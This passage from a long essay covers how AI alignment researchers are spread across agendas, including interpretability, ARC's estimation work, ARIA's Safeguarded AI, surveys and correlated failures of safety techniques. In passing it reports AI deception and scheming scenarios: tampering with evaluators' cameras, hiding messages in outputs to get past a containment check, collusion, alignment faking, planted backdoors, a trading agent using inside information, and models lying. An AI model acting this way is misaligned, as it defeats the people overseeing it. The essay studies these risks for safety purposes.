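The effect of shrinking the ambitious programme depends on which of Kitcher's two return functions applies. Suppose it shrinks from 50 people to five. If returns diminish at the 5% rate in the earlier example, the last person's contribution becomes about nine times as large. If the programme instead needs 50 people to reach its full potential and follows the S-shaped curve, the last person's contribution grows until about 25 remain and then falls. With five people left, that contribution is about a third of its peak, though still larger than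 the fiftieth person's was, and the programme has less than 3% of its potential chance of success.

The first picture seems closer to the truth for work on small models. Eight people wrote the parameter paper, four of them as core contributors, and Gao says a researcher can often understand one of his group's circuits in a day. A few teams of this size could keep the programme going, and each would become more valuable as others left. But Barez and colleagues note that training one relative of the SAE on a nine-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of hours of processor time. For the largest models, the ambitious programme may need more computing than any small group can afford, however talented.

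AI labour could reduce the number of people needed, but Barez and colleagues point out that if an automated system misreads features in a consistent way, it can repeat the mistake across all of them. A programme with five people and a thousand AI agents might also produce far more explanations than anyone could check.

### When the minority should stop

The remaining researchers can always say that the last tool was wrong and the next one will be better. After the SAE results this was a fair answer, because taking apart parameters really is a different method. If it is not to become an answer to everything, they should say in advance what would change their minds. Gao names a milestone but no deadline. Three kinds of evidence would count heavily:

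- Accuracy stops improving. GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters, less than twice as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart. If several well-funded teams still cannot explain a network of that size by the end of 2028, in a form that withstands the stronger adversary, full understanding of much larger systems is probably out of reach for any purpose that matters soon.
- Costs grow faster than networks do. If a network ten times larger takes a hundred times as much work to explain, the explanations will fall further behind with each generation of AI, even if the labour is cheap.
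- Accurate explanations turn out not to help. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and ask other teams to find it. If teams with a nearly complete explanation do no better than teams with probes and prompts, the programme is not delivering what Gao wants from it.

The first result alone might only justify a change of method. The first two together would suggest that success will come too late, and the third would remove much of the reason to want it. But the third test has to be fair. Marks complains that researchers have often picked tasks where interpretability was unlikely to have an advantage, and a small model may be too simple to hide a goal well. A failure would be stronger evidence if the simple methods had already failed to find the planted goal.

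Researchers should not abandon parameter decomposition because of one more disappointing experiment with SAEs, or commit to it for another five years because of one promising circuit in a tiny model.

An individual researcher can stop before the programme ends. Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to set a fixed period for exploration and to extend it at most once if they have nothing to show on a real task, though it accepts that some research needs longer. Two weeks would be far too short for parameter decomposition, which went through two earlier versions before it worked on a whole language model. Someone joining that work might give herself eighteen months and one extension, and write down before she starts which result would justify the extension.

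## ARC and Safeguarded AI: two searches for mathematical guarantees

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), may abandon an approach before anyone has run an experiment on it, whereas interpretability researchers usually run experiments for months or years first. He said in 2021 that in his theoretical work he drops an alignment algorithm as soon as he can tell one plausible story in which it produces an AI system that deceives people and resists correction. He also drops it if it would make the AI uncompetitive.

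### One story of failure is enough

Christiano alternates between inventing an algorithm and inventing a way for it to fail. In three of his examples, each algorithm is meant to repair the one before:

1. People watch predicted videos of possible futures and score them, and the AI looks for plans that score well. An AI that understands the world better than its judges could tamper with the cameras.
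2. AI assistants point out consequences that the judges missed. But the AI may have learned about events off camera through a training process too large to divide among assistants, so they can't tell the judges everything it knows.
3. Developers search only for models of the world that people can understand. Such a model might describe nothing but atoms, predict the video correctly and still not reveal whether the AI has tampered with the cameras.

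The stories also have to survive scrutiny. Christiano's first version of the last story was inconsistent, because a computer can't completely simulate a world that contains the computer. He then found a version without this flaw and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

This is a strict standard for pursuit because it ignores how likely the failure is. Christiano thought camera tampering was likely eventually but far from certain, and one plausible story of failure was enough for him to look for another method. By this rule he would also drop a method with a 90% chance of working. A developer with nothing better should use that method, but if plenty of other researchers are working on methods that will probably succeed, it makes sense for a few to look for one that doesn't depend on luck. Christiano adds that it is often quicker to think of a failure than to observe one, and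 that he can work this way without knowing what future AI will look like.

He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible story of failure at 25–50% and considered that high enough to gamble on. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. If the search failed, he expected it to identify simple situations in which misalignment seems unavoidable. Success would produce only an algorithm on paper, and he expected the practical work afterward to be far larger than the theory.

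### Estimating disasters that nobody has seen

ARC now hopes to find such a method by explaining neural networks mathematically. Gao's group at OpenAI wants explanations that people can understand, whereas ARC wants ones that a computer can use to calculate how often a network will do something catastrophic.

Ordinary testing can easily miss rare failures. If an AI system would cause a catastrophe in one situation out of a billion, testers who try a million random situations have only a 0.1% chance of seeing it. ARC therefore wants to work from the network's parameters, also called weights, without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by an ARC researcher, illustrates the idea with the question of what share of whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors.

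Suppose somebody runs a computation on 1,000 of a billion numbers and gets an even result for 530 of them. A pollster would estimate that 53% of all the results are even. ARC's kind of estimator starts by assuming that even and odd results are equally common and that one number's result is no evidence about another's. The 30 extra even results therefore don't change its estimate for the unchecked numbers, and its overall estimate rises only from 50% to about 50.000003%. ARC calls this approach mechanistic. The estimate will be bad if the assumptions are wrong. ARC is betting that whenever this happens, the object being analyzed has some structure that explains the error, and that researchers can give the estimator a description of this structure as advice.

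ARC's full plan is to watch a network during training, record structure as it forms, turn those records into advice, estimate the chance of catastrophe, and train the network to lower the estimate. ARC wants to watch training because most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that the finished code reveals nothing except what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, studying them after training would be hopeless.

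| What the plan needs | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from a network's weights | One beats random sampling for simple networks, averaged over random weights |
| A way to find the structure that training adds | ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | A series of well-defined questions that ARC has hardly started on |
| A definition of the behaviour to reward | The most neglected part, in the researcher's opinion |
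| A way to detect good results that come about for the wrong reasons (optional) | Nobody has stated it as a precise conjecture |

The working estimator is a real result, but developers don't deploy networks with random weights. Most of the danger would come from structure that training adds, which ARC understands much less well. The researcher writes that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC's earlier plan, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, named finding the explanations as the main technical risk. ARC was more hopeful about checking whether a particular result occurred because of a given explanation, and expected significant progress within six months. That task is close to the one in the last row of the table, which is now mostly on hold.

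### Questions that Matolcsi could not answer

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical that the agenda was viable. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he worries about facts that have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which is simply a regularity in its data. An explanation of the model has to include some facts like this as given. But if it can also include as given that the model always behaves well when people ask it to, the explanation could fail to reveal that the model is only pretending.

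ARC then planned to use a scoring rule to choose which facts to explain within a limited computing budget. Matolcsi could not see how such a rule would work, because a model's hidden plans may not improve its performance, and the rule would have to select them while leaving out countless other irrelevant details. He also asked what would happen if the AI built another AI or hired people, since an explanation of the first AI might not show whether its helpers were using legitimate means.

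Matolcsi recalls in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that outsiders usually raised some of these points within minutes. They would ask what kind of mathematical object an explanation was, and he had no answer.

A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to accept unexplained regularities only in data from the outside world. It hopes to find one explanation about as large as the network, so it no longer needs a rule for what to leave out. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out a number of games. The researcher conceded the point about helpers, agreeing that the agenda might align one system but doesn't guarantee that the systems built by that system will be aligned.

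This answers Matolcsi by making the task harder. It also makes failure easier to recognise, because ARC can no longer dismiss an awkward result as a fact that needs no explanation. The researcher thinks this is good for "either succeeding or failing faster".

Another member of ARC had argued in 2025 that a formal theory of explanations that worked on neural networks would probably be useful even if the larger plan changed. Matolcsi agreed that such a theory would be exciting but doubted that it would avoid the problem of unexplained regularities. After some thought, the ARC member conceded the point for any realistic use in alignment. Matolcsi still thinks there is a decent chance that the research will produce some useful technique along the way. Christiano's 25–50% estimate was for finding an algorithm on paper, so the chance that ARC's methods will be ready in time for the most advanced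 AI must be lower.

### A containment vessel for AI

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, also distrusted tests, but he planned to prove things about what an AI system produces instead of the system itself. From 2024 he directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA funds high-risk work that could change people's view of what is possible and that probably wouldn't happen without its support.

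In mid-2026, on *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they put it in a suitable container. For AI, the container is a secure computer system. If people want a design for a protective mask, the AI produces it inside that system, together with a proof that the design meets a written specification. The proof relies on a mathematical model, checked by human scientists, of the relevant part of the world. The design leaves the container only after a simple program has checked the proof.

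A powerful AI might still hide a message in the engraving. Dalrymple proposes adding perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as choosing the smoothest shape, until only one design satisfies them all and the AI has no choice about what to hand over. He estimates that tasks of this kind generate 5–12% of GDP, so even a perfect version would not cover most of the economy's work.

When Dalrymple set out the approach in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years. Critics thought that was absurdly short, and one suggested 30 to 60. The theory is roughly on his schedule, with usable tools due at the end of 2027. But he now thinks the approach would already have had to be ready to work as a strategy for preventing anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

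### What ARIA stopped, and why

ARIA originally divided the programme into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In November 2025 it stopped choosing a team for the main phase of the machine-learning work, due to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary commercial progress to soon supply the AI abilities the team would have developed. ARIA moved £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to the mathematical tools.

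ARIA then refocused the programme on cybersecurity. It dropped a planned second round of applications in areas such as power grids and supply chains, though existing projects continued. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to provide powerful AI than letting people chat with it directly. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the hypothesis was that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but fast progress had disproved this.

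Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Her revised plan, published in May as *Safeguarded AI*, gives up another part of the original. ARIA had hoped to build an international consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through systems that check its work. Ammann thinks a timely consensus has become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient. Dalrymple attributes the lower likelihood to reports that China is trying to make its own advanced chip-making equipment, an effort he thinks leaves governments with little reason to agree to slow down.

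The remaining work has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme that built software with mathematically proven components. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs take a great deal of labour as systems grow, and Ammann hopes AI agents can do it. Dalrymple also expects well-behaved AI systems could use the tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against dangerous ones.

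ARIA cut the machine-learning team because others would do the work anyway, and gave up on the original goal because the political agreement it depended on had become unlikely. It kept the tools because they had other uses. A failure of the mathematics did not prompt any of these changes, so a researcher who had tracked only the theory's chance of success would have seen no reason for them.

### Two researchers who became less worried

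Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple also lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. He writes in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* that AI development will probably lead to acceptable systems by default, but that a 5–8% risk is unacceptable and deserves more effort. By the time of the podcast a few months later, his estimate was below 5%.

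Dalrymple explains his reasons in *Dialogue*, a conversation with Gabriel Alfour from the same January. He thinks recent language models have gone beyond imitating human values and have grasped what it means to be good. On this view, the most efficient way to make an AI capable is to have it learn almost all human concepts, including moral ones. He says his confidence returned partly through long conversations with the models, and admits that this will make some people suspicious. Alfour replies that people who spend many hours with a language model also train themselves to think like it. He adds that the models often lie, and Dalrymple agrees. Dalrymple's change of mind is sincere, but others have little reason to copy it, since he says he can't pass on the evidence.

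Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left his job in December 2025. Transformer reports that he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he cites an experiment in which an AI trading agent used inside information under pressure, but almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged it. In another, training a model against a lie detector reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He adds that models write out much of their reasoning and that nobody has caught one planning to take over the world. He concludes that existing tools "will probably suffice", and would rather see people work on problems such as bioterrorism, factory farming and the concentration of power.

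Garriga-Alonso is less confident than the post's title suggests. He writes there that he isn't fully convinced, and he told an Anthropic researcher that if everyone in alignment quit, "we'd be in terrible shape". In his profile for the research training programme MATS, he calls alignment basically solved for current models but still wants people to prepare for future ones. He argues that the field already has enough people for the job and doesn't need one more.

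Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to fail once models are superhuman. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that leading researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe were 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

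### What a backup is worth

Garriga-Alonso didn't leave because he thought speculative agendas would fail. He left because he thought the field wouldn't need them. An agenda that serves as a backup changes the outcome only if everything else fails and it then succeeds:

added chance of a good outcome = P(other approaches fail) × P(this one succeeds, given that they fail)

Suppose ARC's agenda has a 5% chance of succeeding if all the other approaches fail. If there is a 20% chance that they all fail, the agenda raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.20 × 0.05, or one percentage point. If there is a 60% chance, it adds three points. So two people who agree about ARC's mathematics can still differ by a factor of three on the agenda's value because they disagree about how likely the other approaches are to fail.

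Dalrymple's change of mind has a larger effect. If his extinction estimates roughly match the chance that other approaches fail, the same backup, with its 5% chance of success, would reduce the risk of extinction by about 2.3 percentage points at the middle of his old range and about 0.3 at the middle of his new one. Even 0.3 points is a lot when human extinction is at stake, but the case for working on the backup is now about a seventh as strong, even though ARC's chance of success hasn't changed.

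The second probability in the formula is the agenda's chance of success if the other approaches fail. This is probably lower than its overall chance, because if the others fail, alignment is probably harder than people hoped. Suppose the others fail 20% of the time, and the agenda would succeed 6% of the time when they succeed and 1% of the time when they fail. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1%, or 5%. As a backup, it adds 20% of 1%, or 0.2 percentage points, rather than the 1 point you would get by using the overall 5%.

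This is the best argument for Christiano's strict rule. He rejects every algorithm that needs the facts to turn out well and looks for one that would still work when more optimistic methods fail. The rule may lower his chance of finding anything, but it should raise the share of his successes that come when the field needs them. Safeguarded AI had some of the same appeal, since its container was supposed to work even if the AI inside was hostile.

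The backup also has to be ready in time, and developers have to realise they need it and agree to use it. If the chance of all that is only one in three, the three points in the pessimistic case shrink to one. Safeguarded AI's original plan ran into trouble at this stage.

### People who could be working elsewhere

An obvious objection is that low-odds work absorbs people whom likelier approaches need. The formula leaves this cost out, because it treats the other approaches' chance of failure as fixed. Suppose the backup needs 20 researchers, who could instead reduce that chance by two percentage points (all of these numbers are invented):

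| Other approaches' chance of failure | Chance of a good outcome if the 20 work on the backup | Chance if they join the other approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 82% |
| 60% | 43% | 42% |

The objection therefore succeeds only for the optimist. An optimist as confident as Garriga-Alonso might reject both options, because if the other approaches already have enough people, the 20 would do more good outside alignment.

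People who defend the backup can reply that its researchers often wouldn't have joined the other approaches. ARC can give self-contained problems to academics who each know one kind of mathematical system well. If a physicist spends a year on one of these problems, a team that monitors chatbots probably hasn't lost a recruit. But this reply doesn't cover the people ARC needs to work out what an AI should be aligned to. They have to understand both ARC's methods and the wider alignment problem, and its researcher thinks there are few of them. They could contribute to many other agendas, which lose that help when they work on ARC's.

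How much effort a backup agenda wastes also depends on how quickly people leave it once the field no longer needs it. A team can easily keep going because its work is on schedule, so it should regularly re-estimate both its own chance of success and the chance that other approaches will fail. Dalrymple had already decided that ARIA would probably fund no machine-learning team, but he was still going ahead with the selection when a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

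## How alignment researchers are spread across agendas, and how their bets could fail together

A backup agenda is most valuable if it can succeed when the others fail, and a field can look for that quality when deciding what to support. AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna recommended something similar in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), while the field was still small. Nobody knew how advanced AI would work, so she wanted different teams to start from different assumptions, which would make it more likely that at least some teams were right.

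One such assumption is that future AI will resemble today's. Researchers who accept it tend to experiment on existing systems, while those who doubt it tend to derive safety properties from first principles. They also disagree about whether to write down what an AI system should do or let it learn this from people, and whether to build it as a single agent or as a modular system with many separate parts. Krakovna thought too few people were working on modular systems and on less popular ways of training AI. She called MIRI's research "somewhat controversial" but considered it quite useful, because it combined assumptions that no other group was exploring.

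By this standard, a project can deserve support even if most people doubt its assumptions. Krakovna required the assumptions to be reasonable, which is an important condition because almost any eccentric project has assumptions of its own. Variety can still help. In 2017 some researchers had just taught an AI system to do a backflip by learning from human preferences. Others were trying to define safe behaviour directly, in one case by breaking the world down into about 20 billion variables. The first approach grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly and is now a standard step in making a chatbot.

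### What researchers think of their own field

In 2024, few alignment researchers seemed to think their field was on course. That April, AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment team, surveyed about 125 of them. It asked how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most fields. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, add that respondents generally did not think current agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

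AE Studio now says on its website that fewer than 10% of alignment researchers expect current methods to succeed before AGI arrives. It gives no source, but the figure probably comes from this survey. If so, it is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, and the rest include people who chose the middle of the scale.

AE Studio specialises in what it calls neglected approaches and invites funders to support them, so it has an interest in this result. Berg and colleagues are open about their enthusiasm for these approaches, and they published the anonymised data for others to check. The sample is a bigger problem, because they recruited almost everyone through a post on the forum LessWrong. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, though 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

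Berg and colleagues conclude that the field should pursue more neglected approaches. The answers about coverage are better evidence for this than the pessimism about being on track, because they are about the variety of approaches. The pessimism doesn't establish the conclusion, since a respondent could be pessimistic because the best agendas have too few people.

Survey respondents also rated interpretability and evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, as the most promising directions. Methods for correcting present models came next, followed by plans to have AI solve alignment, and then theory. Respondents accurately predicted one another's ratings. Like Kitcher's chemists, then, they largely agree about which methods are best, and they could all choose the same few agendas as a result. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular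 partly because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious results.

### Counting heads

According to one count, 68 active technical AI safety organisations had about 620 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025, roughly double the 300 estimated for 2022. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates staff by agenda. The table shows its estimates for a selection of agendas, with the number of papers and posts it lists for each over the year to November 2025.

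| Agenda | What researchers do | Estimated full-time equivalents | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by training them on feedback about their outputs | More than 500 | At least 18 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a network | 100–200 | 33 |
| Safeguards | Add filters and monitors around a finished model | More than 100 | 6 |
| Sparse coding | Break activations into features, mostly with sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
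| Chain of thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 | 17 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 | 22 |
| Neglected approaches | Try out overlooked ideas (AE Studio's own agenda) | 15 | 3 |
| Hyperstition studies | Study how stories about AI in training data affect AI | 1–10 | 4 |

The two counts differ in whom they include. The staff count includes only 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Arb Research's figure for iterative alignment includes the teams that turn raw models into products at most large developers. If engineers who train chatbots to be helpful and harmless are alignment researchers, the field is nearly twice as large as the staff count, and close to half of it works on a single agenda.

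Interpretability is one of the largest groups outside the companies' product teams. In the staff count, interpretability organisations employ about 120 people, agent foundations organisations employ eight, and ARC employs four. But the count puts each organisation in one category, so all 40 people it lists at Anthropic appear under interpretability, although the company also has teams working on oversight, control and several other problems. The count also lists one organisation twice and misses academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety.

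Arb Research says its staff spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, and some of its ranges span a factor of ten. Output counts partly reflect publishing habits, which is why sparse coding has perhaps a tenth as many people as iterative alignment but more than twice as many listed outputs. Sparse coding's 44 outputs appeared in a year when Google DeepMind's team was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, although many of the projects must have started before the bad results came out.

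Both sources estimate that the field grows about 20% a year, which would bring the staff count to nearly 800 by the end of 2026. Interpretability and training on feedback each have at least ten times as many people as agent foundations. The exact figures are doubtful, but errors in them couldn't explain an imbalance this large.

### Seventy agendas are not seventy bets

The field may be less diverse than the roughly 70 agendas in Arb Research's review suggest. According to the review's *Methodology*, an agenda may be defined by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The editors split and merged many agendas while they worked, so the total depends on where they drew the lines. Agendas also share work. One OpenAI paper, on the internal features behind emergent misalignment, appears under three agendas as well as in the company's own entry.

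The review also records which of the 13 core problems Dalrymple listed in 2023 each agenda might help solve. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* lists 29 agendas for the risk that a model's goals carry over badly to new situations, and 26 for the risk that a superintelligent system fools its human supervisors. It lists only three for the danger that somebody else deploys an unsafe system first, and none for the possibility that any plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe would be too complex for people to check.

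These totals are the editors' guesses, and one agenda can count towards several problems. Twenty-nine agendas aimed at the same problem may still attack it in different ways. They are valuable as alternatives if any one of them would be enough for safe AI. But if safe AI requires solving several of the 13 problems, extra agendas for one problem can't make up for having none for another.

Suppose three approaches each have a 30% chance of solving alignment. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the field has a 66% chance of at least one success. If they all succeed or all fail together, that chance is only 30%, and the second and third approaches don't improve it.

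Real agendas probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose all three depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, for instance that AI systems will not learn to deceive people before anyone can detect it. If it is true, each approach has an independent 60% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each approach still has a 30% chance overall, but the field's chance is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47%. The field then considers adding a fourth agenda:

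| The fourth agenda | Its own chance of success | What it adds to the field's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the same assumption | 30% | 1.9 percentage points |
| Independent of the other three | 10% | 5.3 points |
| Can work only if the assumption is false | 10% | 10 points |

The independent 10% agenda adds almost three times as much as another 30% agenda of the usual kind, and it would still add more if its chance of success were only 4%. The agenda in the last row adds its full 10 points because it succeeds only when all the others fail. A newcomer who compares agendas only by how likely they are to work would choose the usual 30% agenda over the independent one, even if their probability estimates were accurate.

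### Techniques that fail in the same conditions

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) tried to work out which alignment techniques share weaknesses. They started from defence in depth, the practice of using several imperfect safeguards so that a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

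They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback: RLHF, a version of RLHF in which an AI gives the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The table gives their verdicts on these six.

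| Could this condition defeat the technique? | Training on feedback | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra cost or lower performance | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI systems collude | Yes, unless people give all the feedback | Yes | No | Unclear |
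| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The three feedback techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, and Dung and Mai think combining them could cover almost every condition. By their analysis, the combination would still be vulnerable if good behaviour generalised poorly. Nobody had yet built debate into a leading model, so they also want research on whether the two techniques can work together.

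They conclude that researchers should often choose a less reliable technique that fails in different circumstances from other techniques over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They also recommend keeping some techniques in reserve. For example, if AI systems started to resist being shut down, developers would benefit from having another training method ready.

Dung and Mai's treatment of the seventh technique, iterated amplification, shows how rough these judgements are. In this technique, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve, and the results train a stronger system. Dung and Mai warn that the systems solving the easier tasks might deceive people or collude, but later count the technique among those with the fewest weaknesses. They describe their analysis as exploratory. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible,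 so two techniques that share five weaknesses, each unlikely to cause failure, could be a safer pair than two that share one weakness likely to cause it.

Experiments offer some direct evidence that apparently different safety methods can all fail to fix the same fault. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and training on adversarial prompts did not remove it, even in combination. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the result doesn't show how often models develop one naturally.

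A capable AI system might also make safeguards fail together by looking for an action that gets past all of them. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) argues for combining many techniques, but concedes for this reason that its weakest assumption may be that the techniques fail independently. It responds that an AI system wouldn't know exactly which defences people had put in place. That helps only if developers can keep the defences secret from a system that may have read about them in its training data or helped to build them.

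Dung and Mai compare techniques, but the same reasoning applies to whole agendas. Arb Research summarises the thinking behind iterative alignment as a chain of about ten assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth and that a model can't deceive people well without practice. The more than 500 people working on iterative alignment are therefore betting on roughly the same assumptions. The alternatives share a weakness too. Scientist AI and iterated amplification would both be expensive or less capable than ordinary systems, so both could fail because no company will use them. Safeguarded AI's original plan depended on similar cooperation. Funding all three might therefore protect the field against failures of iterative alignment no better than funding one.

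### Who could change the mix

In the simulations described earlier, variety came from stubbornness and from few links between scientists. In other simulations, it came from distrust between groups and from mild confirmation bias. Philosophers who have compared these mechanisms as possible policies reject most of them. They argue that nobody should encourage bias or distrust to get more variety, and that limiting communication would waste good data. But they accept limits on communication between teams that are checking the same result. For example, four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project worked separately to produce images of a black hole before comparing them, so that they wouldn't copy one another's mistakes.

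These philosophers favour three other measures: using funders to coordinate research, requiring companies to share their findings, and recruiting and promoting a wider range of people. A few groups can work on unlikely ideas permanently, so not every scientist has to divide her time between likely and unlikely ones. Funders would need to protect these groups with long grants and compensate them for their lower chance of making a discovery.

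Sharing matters because company scientists can read everyone else's results while keeping their own private. In a simulation by Wu, a small group that did this became more likely to find the right answer, but the rest of the community did not benefit. The same could happen in alignment, where companies employ a large share of the researchers. A rule that let companies keep findings private for only a fixed time would preserve some of their incentive to do the research.

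The argument for wider recruitment is that people with different backgrounds bring different assumptions. In AE Studio's survey, men outnumbered women by at least five to one, and only four respondents called themselves conservative. The women were more likely than the men to want alignment to draw on other disciplines. But the sample included at most about 20 women, so this is weak evidence that recruiting more women would change which agendas people pursue, although there are other good reasons to recruit them.

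Funders probably have the most direct influence. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports at least ten of the agendas in Arb Research's review, including work on sparse autoencoders, emergent misalignment and tamper-resistant open models. It also paid for the review. A funder with that much reach can see what the portfolio lacks. But if its staff share a mistaken assumption or change their priorities, all of those agendas could suffer at once.

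A second large funder reduces this risk if it makes its own judgements. *Methodology* lists Coefficient Giving's request for proposals and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project among recent attempts to map AI safety research. The two organisations also fund some of the same agendas, such as lie detection and unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. There can be good reasons for this overlap, but to add variety the funders would have to compare their portfolios by assumption as well as by topic, and identify which grants would all become worthless if a particular assumption were false.

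Krakovna suggested that funders could reject weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery. Suppose a funder has money for ten grants and receives 30 acceptable applications, 24 of which rely on the same popular assumption. Reviewers who favour that assumption might give all ten grants to those 24. A lottery would give those 24 eight grants on average, and the other six applications two. A lottery can't fund an agenda that nobody has proposed, so a funder who has identified a specific gap should set aside money for it and look for applicants.

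Training programmes reach people before they have specialised, which is when Viola thought a field could divide its labour most easily. If a field of 620 people grows by 20% in a year, it gains about 124 people. Sending six of them to a ten-person agenda would enlarge it by more than half without anyone having to abandon a project. Finding supervisors would be difficult, though, and six trainees could overwhelm a team of ten for a year. An agenda with 100 researchers can offer many more mentors than one with ten, so a programme that accepts every good mentor will reproduce the existing distribution of researchers. To change it, the programme would have to reserve places for small agendas and perhaps pay their senior researchers to teach.

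### The case for concentration

There are good arguments for putting more people on the leading agendas instead. One is that time may be short. The organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields surveyed attendees in February 2026, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. On that forecast, an agenda that needs ten years to mature would probably arrive too late. In the worked example, the independent 10% agenda added 5.3 percentage points. If it had only a one in three chance of being ready in time, it would add 1.8 points, slightly less than a fourth agenda of the usual kind that was ready now.

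Spreading 620 people evenly over 70 agendas would also leave fewer than nine on each. That may be enough for mathematics, but probably not for training large models or testing them thoroughly. If an agenda needs a minimum team size to make progress, several teams below that size could together achieve less than one team above it.

Funders who want variety may also support weak ideas. AE Studio argues for taking "many shots on goal", because even if each neglected approach has only a small chance of working, trying enough of them makes a success much more likely. Twenty such approaches with five people each would take 100 researchers, about a sixth of the staff count. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 18%. At 0.1% each, it would be 2%. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% idea from a 0.1% idea by reading a proposal, but a funder can ask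 what the approach assumes, how it could lead to a safe system and what early result would count against it, and turn down applicants who have no answer.

Gradual AI progress gives some researchers another reason to concentrate on the same agendas. Transformer reports that fewer people now think developers must get alignment right on the first try, because companies release one model after another and can learn from each. Leike argues that Anthropic can improve its safeguards "incrementally with our models". If progress stays gradual, the most useful work may be on the methods that companies already use.

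This argument assumes, as iterative alignment does, that dangerous failures will appear while people can still correct them. If that is false, the mainstream agendas could fail together, and the argument for concentrating on them would fail too. Companies also have commercial reasons to train models on feedback, so they would employ most of those 500 people whatever funders and newcomers decided.

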